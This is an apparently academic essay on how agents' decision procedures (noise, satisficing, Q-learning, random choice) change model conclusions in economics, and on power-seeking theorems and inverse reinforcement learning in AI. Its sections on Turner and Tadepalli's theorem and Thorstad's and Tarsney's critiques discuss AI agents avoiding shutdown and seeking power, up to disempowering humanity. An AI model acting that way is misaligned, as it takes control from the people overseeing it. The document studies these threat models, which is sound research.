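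"Eventually" can be a very long time. Xu and Zhao explain the delay using a market in which two firms choose among 100 prices. Some experiments move the firms towards the competitive price, while trying bad prices moves them back. The update adds 90% (at γ = 0.9) of the program's highest estimate to what the price earned, so an estimate that had fallen very low can rise even after the price earns nothing.

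They approximate the process by a random walk of $L$ steps. Each experiment moves the walk forward with probability $p$ and back with probability $q$. If we write $\Delta$ for the difference $p-q$, the expected number of experiments before it arrives is

$$H = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[L - \frac{q}{\Delta}\Big(1 - (q/p)^L\Big)\right]$$

With $L = 20$, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, this comes to 180 experiments. Swapping the two probabilities raises it to about 99,500. Doubling the length of the walk raises these figures to 380 and about 330 million. When both firms experiment at random, the walk usually tends backwards unless they discount the future heavily or learn slowly. If at least one firm never tries unprofitable prices, the walk tends forwards and the firms reach the competitive price in a reasonable time.

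So a modeller who runs 100,000 rounds at the original settings will see programs that contribute. This is compatible with the theorem that, as experiments become rarer, the programs will spend nearly all of an unlimited future keeping. The shorter period is probably the relevant one for a firm or a regulator, since no market stays the same for hundreds of millions of rounds.

### When the experiments themselves follow softmax

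Xu and Zhao's theorem requires every experiment to be about equally likely, whatever the program's estimates are. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows what happens without that requirement, using simpler learners that ignore the future and estimate only the current round's payoff. With epsilon-greedy experiments, these learners always end up keeping. If they instead choose by softmax and the temperature falls towards zero, they can end up contributing forever.

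Dolgopolov gives an exact condition. In the contribution game, let $R = 2g$ be the payoff when both contribute, $P = 2$ the payoff when both keep, and $S = g$ the payoff of a lone contributor. Suppose both keep and estimate contributing at $S$. Each time they both happen to contribute, their estimates move a fraction α of the way towards $R$. Before the $l$-th such accident the estimate is

$$q_l = R - (1-\alpha)^{l-1}(R-S)$$

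Let $z$ be the number of joint accidents that brings it up to $P$. The learners contribute in the long run if

$$2\sum_{l=1}^{z}(P - q_l) < R - P$$

Under softmax with a low temperature $T$, a learner tries an action that seems worse by $d$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-d/T}$. The left-hand side is the sum of the gaps that the two learners must overcome by chance to start contributing, and the right-hand side is the gap that one of them must overcome to stop. As the temperature falls, the learners spend nearly all their time in whichever state is harder to leave, contributing or not contributing.

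With α = 0.05 and $g = 1.8$, three joint accidents are enough. The left-hand side is 0.67 and the right-hand side is 1.6, so the learners contribute. With $g = 1.5$ the two sides are 4.2 and 1, so they keep. The outcome switches at a $g$ of about 1.7. At $g = 1.8$, cutting the learning rate α to 0.005 raises the left-hand side to 4.8, so the learners keep. Dolgopolov proves that a low enough learning rate always makes them keep.

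The form of the noise therefore makes little difference to a maximizer in this game, but it can decide the long-run outcome for a learner. Maximizers mostly keep their money whether their errors are softmax or epsilon-greedy. Under some conditions, however, a learner with softmax errors may contribute almost all the time while one with epsilon-greedy errors almost never does. Checking the two forms of noise on maximizers would give a modeller no reason to expect this difference.

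### Learners that remember the last round

Other recent work finds lasting cooperation, but among agents with a memory. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study Q-learners that can base their choice on what both players did in the previous round. They never lower the experiment rate, reasoning that a pricing program in a changing market has to keep experimenting. Because such programs never settle down, Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the programs spend cooperating.

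Cooperation mostly takes the form of a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A player contributes after a round in which both did the same thing, and keeps after a round in which they differed. Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily random fluctuations in the estimates upset this rule and how easily they upset the rule of always keeping. For the contribution game, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be the more stable of the two becomes

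$$\gamma > \frac{4-2g}{(1-\varepsilon)(2g-2-\varepsilon g)}$$

At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.85, this requires $g$ above about 1.6. The condition is a rule of thumb that they did not prove, but it predicted well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of settings for the prisoner's dilemma. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

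Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners with this memory can move from always keeping to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof assumes that the starting estimates are high enough and that both players choose using a single table of estimates. In Xu and Zhao's account, cooperation breaks down because Alice and Bob come to hold different estimates, which can't happen when they share a table.

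*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that, instead of using Q-learning, hold beliefs about their rivals' strategies, test them against what they observe, and respond to them with softmax-like choices. They also try out new beliefs at random, but less often when they expect to do well. The player who expects the least is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so the arrangements that last are those in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other well enough, then with suitable learning settings each firm earns more than the competitive profit in every long-run outcome.

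The six sets of assumptions compare as follows:

| | What the agents remember | How they experiment | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Two estimates | At a fixed rate, while the learning rate shrinks to zero | Mostly contribute, if $g$ is high enough, experiments are rare enough and the starting estimates allow it |
| Xu and Zhao | One estimate per action | At a rate that shrinks to zero, while the learning rate stays fixed | Keep, possibly after a very long time |
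| Dolgopolov | Two estimates of the current round's payoff | By softmax, with a temperature that shrinks to zero | Contribute if $g$ and the learning rate are high enough, otherwise keep |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | The previous round | At a fixed rate | Mostly contribute, if $g$ is high enough and the agents are patient |
| Bertrand and colleagues | The previous round, with one table for both players | At a fixed low rate | Win-stay, lose-shift, given high starting estimates |
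| Wang and Wu | Recent public signals | Less often when they expect to do well | Profits above the competitive level |

The last three rows don't count as reversals of what a maximizer would do. When players can respond to the past, patient maximizers can also sustain cooperation, because a player who exploits others now may be worse off later. Learning affects which of several equilibria the players reach. The memoryless programs are better evidence for the claim, because contributing is never a best response for them. Their cooperation reverses a conclusion that holds under every standard form of noise. With epsilon-greedy experiments, the reversal may last only for a limited time, though that time is often very long.

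### The best tax on white daisies

Which policy works best can also depend on the decision procedure. *Impact of Diverse Behavioral Theories on Environmental Management* (Janssen, 2016) tests five decision theories in Daisyworld, a simulated world where white daisies reflect sunlight and cool the ground around them, while black daisies absorb it and warm the ground. Both kinds reproduce best at about 22.5°C. Janssen added people who walk around and pick daisies. They get utility from the daisies they hold and from leisure, have children if they do well, and die if their utility falls to zero. If they pick too many white daisies, the world overheats and the daisies stop growing.

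The five kinds of agent decide as follows:

- Rational agents work out the utility of four possible actions for the current step and take the best.
- Satisficers stay where they are if their utility is above a threshold, and go looking for daisies if it isn't.
- Norm-followers pick the colour that most of their neighbours pick, as long as they are doing well enough.
- Planners form an intention from their own taste, their neighbours' choices and the distance to each daisy, and may find that somebody else gets there first.
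- Habitual agents repeat actions in proportion to the utility those actions have brought them.

The agents in the last group are habitual only in a loose sense, because rewards drive their behaviour. In the model by Miller and co-authors, habits grow with repetition alone.

Without a tax, the rational agents usually strip the world of daisies and die out, while the habitual agents maintain a large population. Janssen then taxed white daisies by confiscating a fraction of each one picked. The best tax was 0.45 for rational agents and planners, 0.3 for norm-followers, 0.2 for satisficers and zero for habitual agents. The next table shows the average utility of each kind of agent under each of these taxes.

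| Tax | Rational | Satisficing | Norm-following | Planning | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 2.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 2.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
| 0.45 | 2.47 | 1.66 | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.26 |

A government that believed its citizens were habitual would set no tax, and if they were actually rational, their utility would be 0.00. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since a tax of 0.45 on habitual agents lowers their utility from 2.90 to 2.26. The "best" tax of 0.2 for satisficers can't be the one that maximizes their average utility, because they do better at 0.3, and even slightly better at zero. For them, at least, "best" must refer to something else, such as the size of the population.

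Janssen found that a tax between 0.4 and 0.5 avoided the worst outcomes under all five theories. When 20 agents of each kind shared one world, the best tax was again about 0.45. Without a tax, no agents were left after 1,000 steps, because those who took the most in the short run crowded out the others and then caused the collapse. So although the exact optimum depends on the procedure, a policymaker who doesn't know how people decide could still choose a reasonable tax.

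Janssen did not run rational agents with added noise, so we don't know whether the best tax of 0.45 would have survived random errors. Janssen attributes the habitual agents' success partly to their not always picking a daisy when they could, and they also sometimes wander at random. A rational agent that idled by mistake in a tenth of its turns would also spare some daisies, and might need a lower tax. Some of the apparent effect of the decision procedure could therefore be an effect of noise.

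Janssen's rational agents are also short-sighted, maximizing utility only for the current step. An agent that has used up the daisies around it sits still and enjoys its leisure, even though moving on would be better in the long run. A rational agent that planned ahead might behave differently and call for a different tax. Janssen stresses that programmers can code each of the five theories in many ways, and considers this a more important lesson than the particular numbers.

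### One theory, three programs

Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, measured how much the way a theory is coded matters. They used Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Janssen's planners also follow. It holds that people act on intentions, which depend on their attitudes, social norms and how much control they think they have. They simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding every six months for 15 years whether to install solar panels. They coded the theory in three ways, one their own and two based on other researchers' earlier models, and gave all three the same data.

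In their own version, a household must first pass a partly random affordability test. It then chooses between panels and its present situation, whichever has the higher utility. In the second version, based on Schwarz and Ernst, affordability is part of the utility of panels instead of a separate test. In the third, based on Rai and Robinson, the affordability test compares the household's income with how soon the panels would pay for themselves. A household that passes installs panels if their utility exceeds a fixed threshold, so it is closer to a satisficer than to a maximizer.

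By the end, 91% of households had panels in the first version, 75% in the second and 58% in the third. Adoption continued for about 14 years in the first version but had almost stopped after two or three years in the other two.

Unlike Janssen, Muelder and Filatova also added errors. They assumed that 44.7% of households learn the true payback time from an installer, and that the others may over- or underestimate it. They tried four distributions of the error with the same average:

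| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 91.0% | 74.8% | 57.6% |
| Uniform errors | 92.3% | 78.1% | 98.4% |
| Normal errors | 91.4% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Poisson errors | 91.2% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Errors based on survey data | 90.7% | 77.4% | 98.2% |

In the first version, errors change adoption by less than two percentage points, whatever their distribution, so someone who had only that version could fairly call the result robust to noise. In the third version, the same errors raise adoption by 24 to 41 points. Whether a conclusion is robust to noise can therefore depend on the procedure.

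The third version is so sensitive because it uses the payback estimate twice, once in the utility of panels and once in the affordability test. Without errors, a household that fails the test tends to keep failing it. With errors, the household gets a new estimate every half-year and may pass on one of the 30. Muelder and Filatova point out that the errors make this test resemble the partly random one in their own version, and adoption then reaches a similar or higher level.

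The three programs also lead to different advice. Suppose the municipality is considering a campaign to tell everyone the true payback time. In the first program, the campaign would make almost no difference, and in the second it would lower adoption by one to three percentage points. In the third, it could cut adoption from 98% to 58%, so a municipality that wanted more solar panels would do better to leave people misinformed.

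Part of the gap between 58% and 91% may come from an unlucky choice of threshold in the third version's affordability test, rather than from how the theory was coded. When Muelder and Filatova varied the most important setting in each version, the results changed by up to 14% in the first, up to 25% in the second and almost 97% in the third, where they raised the threshold from 0.05 to between 0.1 and 0.2. Implausibly, adoption in the third version also rose from 58% to as much as 81% when households had to spend time and money to find out about solar panels instead of getting the information free.

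## Which conclusions survive a change of procedure, and why?

Unlike the conclusions in the daisy and solar panel examples, some conclusions hold even when agents decide in very different ways. One of the best-known predictions in economics holds even for shoppers who choose at random, and a theorem about power-seeking AI covers even agents that try to do as badly as possible.

### Shoppers who choose at random

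Gary Becker, whom Simon quoted on falling demand, made the argument in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost $1 a cup. The shopper has no preferences and spends a random share of the money on coffee, with every share equally likely. If the income is $I$, the price of coffee is $p$ and the share is $\alpha$, the shopper buys $\alpha I/p$ cups of coffee. On average, that is

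$$\bar x = \frac{\bar\alpha\, I}{p}$$

where $\bar\alpha$, the average share, is one half. A crowd of such shoppers buys five cups of coffee each on average. If the price of coffee rises to $2, the average falls to 2.5. Peck (2006) points out that the shares needn't be equally likely, as long as their average lies strictly between zero and one. A maximizer with a suitable utility function, who always spends the same share on coffee, would have the same demand as the average random shopper.

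Part of this fall comes from the shoppers being poorer. To remove that effect, we can raise each shopper's income to $15, just enough to buy the old average of five coffees and five teas at the new prices. The shoppers then buy 3.75 coffees on average, still fewer than five.

Becker also considered shoppers who buy whatever they bought last time if they can. With $15 and coffee at $2, someone who used to buy two coffees and eight teas can still do so, but someone who used to buy nine coffees and one tea would now need $19. Even without tea, $15 buys only 7.5 coffees. Demand falls because the heaviest coffee drinkers have to cut down.

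A budget limit alone does not guarantee that people buy less when the price rises. Peck's formula gives a falling demand curve only if the average share of the budget spent on the good rises less than in proportion to the price. Suppose shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality, and spend 20% of their $10 on coffee when it costs $1 a cup and 60% when it costs $2. They buy two cups at the low price and three at the high one, where their budget would allow up to five.

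Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading this as a claim that shoppers who choose at random end up with the right goods. If one shopper likes only coffee and another likes only tea, and both choose at random, each spends half their money, on average, on a drink they don't want. Conclusions about the demand curve therefore still hold when shoppers choose at random instead of maximizing, but conclusions about their welfare do not.

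Israel Kirzner raised a different objection at the time. He pointed out that Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). According to Econlib, Kirzner thought a market could reach equilibrium only if at least some of the people in it acted purposefully.

### Traders who bid at random

Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested a market in which the traders set the prices themselves, at random. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes the experiment's origin. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, Sunder began teaching a course on trading programs. Twelve students, six buyers and six sellers, first traded by hand in a double auction. Buyers could post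 bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a sale took place when the two met. Each seller knew only their own costs, and each buyer knew only what the goods were worth to them. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder to enter one too. Sunder and Gode's program had a single line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and the value of the good. It had no memory and learned nothing. Twelve copies of it, trading with each other, achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

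They also ran random traders who were free to make a loss, and these did much worse. A small market in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) shows why. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome is for the top three buyers to buy from the three cheapest sellers, for a total gain of 24 − 9 = 15. Traders who don't mind losses keep trading until every unit is sold, for a total gain of 30 − 25 = 5, which is an efficiency of 33%. Prices don't affect this figure because they only move money between traders.

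A ban on loss-making trades does not by itself make the auction efficient. As Tubaro points out, the buyer at 10 could buy from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7, and so on. Nobody would lose money, but efficiency would be only 33%. The auction also has to match the buyers willing to pay the most with the sellers willing to accept the least. It tends to do so because the highest bid has priority, and a buyer who may bid up to 10 usually bids more than one who may bid up to 2.

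We can work out how badly this can go in a simple auction. Suppose a seller with no costs has one item. One buyer values it at 1, and a great many others value it at β, which is less than 1. Everyone bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many rivals, one of them will bid almost β, so the keenest buyer wins with probability $1-\beta$. The expected gain is

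$$(1-\beta)\cdot 1 + \beta\cdot\beta = 1-\beta+\beta^2$$

which is never less than 0.75, its value at β = ½. Rivals who value the item much less seldom win it, and when rivals who value it almost as much win it, little is lost. Sunder gives the same lower bound of 75%, and reports that it rises to 81% in a double auction with repeated rounds.

### What the ban on losses assumes

In their 1993 paper, Gode and Sunder treated the ban on loss-making trades as a budget constraint that the market imposes, and concluded that efficiency comes largely from the market's structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A buyer who values a good at $60 may well have $100 to spend. The market's organisers have a reason to refuse a bid of $150, which the buyer couldn't pay, but not a bid of $90. They couldn't tell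 that $90 was too much, because they don't know what the good is worth to the buyer. The ban therefore describes how the traders behave, because it is they who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Economists call this individual rationality.

Gjerstad and Shachat's point is hard to deny, and it makes "zero intelligence" a misleading name. But these traders are still very far from maximizers. All they do is know what a good is worth to them and refuse losses. Sunder later comes close to agreeing with Gjerstad and Shachat, describing random choice within such limits as an extremely weak form of self-interest. But they go too far when they conclude that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an efficient outcome. Tubaro's bad pairing satisfies individual rationality but is inefficient unless the traders can trade again.

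Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people who had already practised for five periods, and 1.74 with programs that learned which offers others were likely to accept and then chose the most profitable offer. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the random traders' average price can miss the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. A modeller who replaced people with random traders would therefore correctly predict who ends up with the goods but overestimate how much prices vary.

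Researchers have also tried procedures other than random bidding in these markets. Sunder cites work with Karim Jamal on traders who have to judge uncertain information about an asset. Some traders applied the rules of probability correctly and others used heuristics that psychologists know to be biased, but the markets converged to the same equilibrium.

### Pac-Man and the ghost

There is a similar result in research on AI risk. In 2021, Alexander Turner and co-authors proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Their proof was about maximizers, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many other decision procedures in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

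Their main example is the maze game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can get a cherry or an apple. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those it accepts. The minimizer always picks the worst outcome.

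| Utility of death | Maximizer | Softmax, T = 1 | Satisficer | Random | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two ways) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 5 (two ways) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0 (two ways) | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The averages are equal because none of these agents treats an outcome differently based on its name. Across all assignments of the utilities, each agent chooses each of the three outcomes equally often, and two of the three involve staying alive.

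Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this retargetability. Let $A$ contain the outcome of death and $B$ the two outcomes with fruit. The agent's parameters θ are, in this example, its three utilities. A procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed permutation φ of the parameters always turns a preference for $A$ into a preference for $B$:

$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(A\mid\varphi\theta) < p(B\mid\varphi\theta) \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

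For the maximizer, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this, and so does swapping death and the apple.

The rest of the proof is counting. If we list the utilities in the order death, cherry, apple, a maximizer chooses death under (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping death with the cherry turns these into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping death with the apple turns them into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are different, and the maximizer survives under each of them, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death. In general, if $n$ permutations work and never produce the same result twice, then

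$$N(B) \ge n\,N(A)$$

where $N(B)$ is the number of assignments under which the agent is more likely to choose from $B$, and $N(A)$ is the number under which it is more likely to choose from $A$. If going right led to 500 kinds of fruit, survival would win by at least 500 to 1.

Assignments that make survival and death equally likely count for neither outcome. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two thirds of assignments strictly favour survival for every procedure they tabulate. But their figures show only one third for the satisficer, which is equally likely to live or die under the other four assignments. The inequality still holds because no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

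The proof covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples include drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them, and picking at random from the top tenth.

### Procedures that the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to an agent that always runs into the ghost, because no permutation of its utilities changes what it does. Nor does it apply to an agent that runs into the ghost out of habit, if the habit formed through repetition alone.

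A less obvious exception is the ordinary satisficer from the house sale, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. Suppose Pac-Man always meets the ghost first and accepts any outcome worth at least 3. It then dies whenever death is worth 10 or 5, as it is in four of the six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer avoids this only because it considers all the acceptable outcomes together and picks one at random. The theorem covers their satisficer but not the one from the house sale.

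The conclusion also depends on what the agent assigns utilities to. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the other four are fatal. An agent that assigns a utility to each move will prefer a fatal one under four fifths of the permutations of its utilities. An agent that assigns utilities to final outcomes will usually climb down, because it can reach many more outcomes if it stays alive. Both agents maximize, and the theorem applies to both, but it predicts opposite behavior for them.

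Turner and Tadepalli apply the definition to the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. A learned policy, such as the self-driving car's, is therefore not an exception either, even though it no longer uses the reward after training. If engineers could permute the rewards, train again and get a policy that heads somewhere else, then training is retargetable, even if each finished policy is fixed.

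Whether they could do so depends on how good the training is. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* under any of the reward functions that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so it can't be retargeted to outcomes in other rooms. With an algorithm that explores several rooms, swapping the rewards for a key in the first room and a sword outside it will send the agent out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

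### Does the count say anything about real AI?

The theorem counts parameter settings but doesn't give the probability that training will produce any of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) bases a critique of the 2021 theorem on this gap, and most of the critique should also apply to that theorem's extensions.

Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make Thorstad a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad narrowly avoided becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations of the values favour a crime, but a decent upbringing is no more likely to produce a criminal. Similarly, a theorem without a model of training cannot show that an AI was lucky to end up with harmless goals.

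This is a strong objection to reading the count as a probability. The theorem can partly accommodate it, because the full definition lets the modeller restrict the parameters to a set Θ of plausible ones, and the permuted parameters must also belong to Θ. If Θ contains only values that a decent upbringing could produce, it excludes the robber's values, and the theorem doesn't apply. The disagreement is then about which goals training could plausibly produce, and neither side settles that. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This refusal shows that the model could tell right from wrong in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do when acting on its own.

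Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the AI can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. We can do the same to Pac-Man by adding nine more ways to die, each with its own animation. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now deaths, and a maximizer with twelve different utilities dies under ten twelfths of the permutations. If real agents would behave like this, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see all the deaths as much the same, then counting outcomes was a poor guide to their behaviour.

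This is the red bus and blue bus problem again. A defender of the theorem could argue that we should count only the outcomes the agent cares to tell apart, and that the world outside Dreamland has far more of them. That is plausible for many goals, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad also argues that even a sound theorem about survival wouldn't show that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Power in the 2021 theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an AI that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and Tadepalli would agree at least in part, since their list of cases in which the result is no cause for concern begins with an AI whose goals match ours.

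### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney defends a more modest version of the idea in response to critiques including an earlier draft of Thorstad's. Tarsney asks what an expected utility maximizer would do if its utilities were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, this maximizer is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the maximizer is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it.

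The first of these results can depend on how agents break ties. Suppose an agent can either take outcome $a$ now or keep open a later choice between $a$ and $b$. Half of all random maximizers prefer $b$ and keep the choice open. The other half prefer $a$, which they can get either way, so they toss a coin. Overall, 75% keep the choice open. Now suppose the agents know they have a tiny chance of slipping when they make the later choice. Those who prefer $a$ will take it at once, and the figure drops to 50%, so a little noise is enough to remove the conclusion in this case. Agents who gain from having the later choice would still keep it open if slips were rare enough.

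A bigger limitation is that real options seldom contain one another. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. The proof uses two kinds of influence. If there are three possible outcomes, an agent with the first kind can rule out one, making the other two equally likely. An agent with the second kind can raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

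| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, and an agent that is hard to please prefers to promote the good one. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing more about how its utilities arise.

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would find such power attractive, unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to try. The argument predicts much less in a world with many powerful actors, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. Tarsney does not claim that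 real AIs will have random goals.

### What the surviving conclusions depend on

All these conclusions hold under conditions much weaker than maximization. When the price of a good rises, average demand for it falls as long as shoppers stay within their budgets and don't respond by spending a much larger share of their money on it. The double auction is efficient as long as traders refuse to trade at a loss and the best offers are matched first. Pac-Man survives under most assignments of utilities to outcomes if it chooses by those utilities and ignores the outcomes' names and order. Many procedures meet each condition, and we can find the exceptions among those that don't.

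The contribution game turned out differently because its prediction depends on a comparison that both noisy and noiseless maximizers make but the Q-learning programs don't. In Daisyworld, no shared condition of this kind kept the best tax the same across procedures.

Conclusions that assume little about the agents tend to be less specific. If we know only that Pac-Man chooses based on utilities, we can predict that it will survive for two thirds of the utility assignments on average, but the same prediction would hold if it were trying to get the worst outcome it could. To predict whether it will go left or right in a particular game, we need to know both its utilities and how it uses them.

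## What goes wrong when an agent with systematic errors is treated as merely noisy?

To predict which way Pac-Man would turn, we had to know both its utilities and how it uses them. Researchers who want an AI to act on someone's behalf have the reverse problem, because they can see what the person does but have to work out what the person wants. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm infers a reward function from the person's behaviour, assigning a value to each step the person could take. An AI can then pursue those rewards for the person.

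The same behaviour can come from different wants, depending on how the person decides. An algorithm that infers wants from behaviour therefore needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns wants into actions, which it inverts. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model of human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. In practice, most algorithms assume that the person is a maximizer, with or without noise, who always takes the best action, chooses by softmax, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy at every step.

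Suppose an AI sees all three of each week's offers and watches the satisficing house seller take $16,000 a hundred weeks in a row, although a buyer with $25,000 turns up every Friday. Using the softmax model, the AI concludes that the seller prefers $16,000 to $25,000, and watching for another hundred weeks would only make it more confident. If the seller then lets the AI handle the sale, it will turn down the higher offer.

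### Which errors the softmax model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far a person may depart from the assumed rule before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They assume the algorithm has unlimited data, so it knows how often the person takes each action in each situation. They apply two standards of reliability. The looser one requires the inferred rewards to make the same policies optimal as the true rewards do. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order as the true rewards do, which matters if the best policy turns out to be impossible and the AI has to choose among the rest.

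We can see the difference with the three options worth 10, 5 and 0. An algorithm that assumes softmax at temperature 1 infers the gap between two options from how often the person chooses each:

$$u_i - u_j = \log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}$$

The table shows the utilities it infers for four people who all have the same utilities, with the lowest inferred utility set to zero. The satisficer comes across the middling option first and usually accepts it, with a 1% chance of ending up with each of the others.

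| How the person chooses | Worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Softmax, T = 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing, with slips | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |

The wrong temperature shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size, which does not change how any two policies compare. For the epsilon-greedy person, the algorithm finds the best option but can't tell the other two apart. If the best option sold out, an AI that relied on these numbers would have no basis for choosing between something worth 5 and something worth nothing. For the satisficer, the algorithm gets even the best option wrong.

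Skalse and Abate proved that this pattern is general. The softmax model recovers the order of all policies if and only if the person also chooses by softmax, at any temperature. It fails to do so even if the person's errors are normal rather than Gumbel. It recovers the best policies if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and most often takes the actions that are best in the long run. The model in which people always choose the best action is not robust to any error.

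The looser condition covers nearly everything we would ordinarily call noise, but it excludes any agent whose usual action is not the best one, as is the case with most systematic errors. A modeller who mistakes these errors for noise won't see a bad fit, because softmax can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action some chance.

### Errors about patience and about the world

When choices come in sequences, the algorithm also needs the person's discount factor for later rewards and a description of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate proved that under any of the three usual rules, an error in either can spoil even the best policies. Even a small error can do a lot of harm, which they had not expected but proved in a later paper (Skalse and Abate 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). However small the error in the discount factor,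 some reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly but are about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function.

Their example has three places, and we can put numbers on it. Someone can walk home directly, which is worth 0, or stop at a café on the way. The person multiplies rewards that are one step away by 0.90, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. From the person's behaviour it correctly infers that the café route is worth 1. It can't observe how that value divides between going into the café and coming out. A reward of −181 for going in and 200 for coming out fits perfectly, since

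$$-181 + 0.91 \times 200 = 1$$

With the person's actual discount factor, the same rewards make the café route worth $-181 + 0.90 \times 200 = -1$, so the AI would send the person straight home. Larger numbers would make the error as large as we like.

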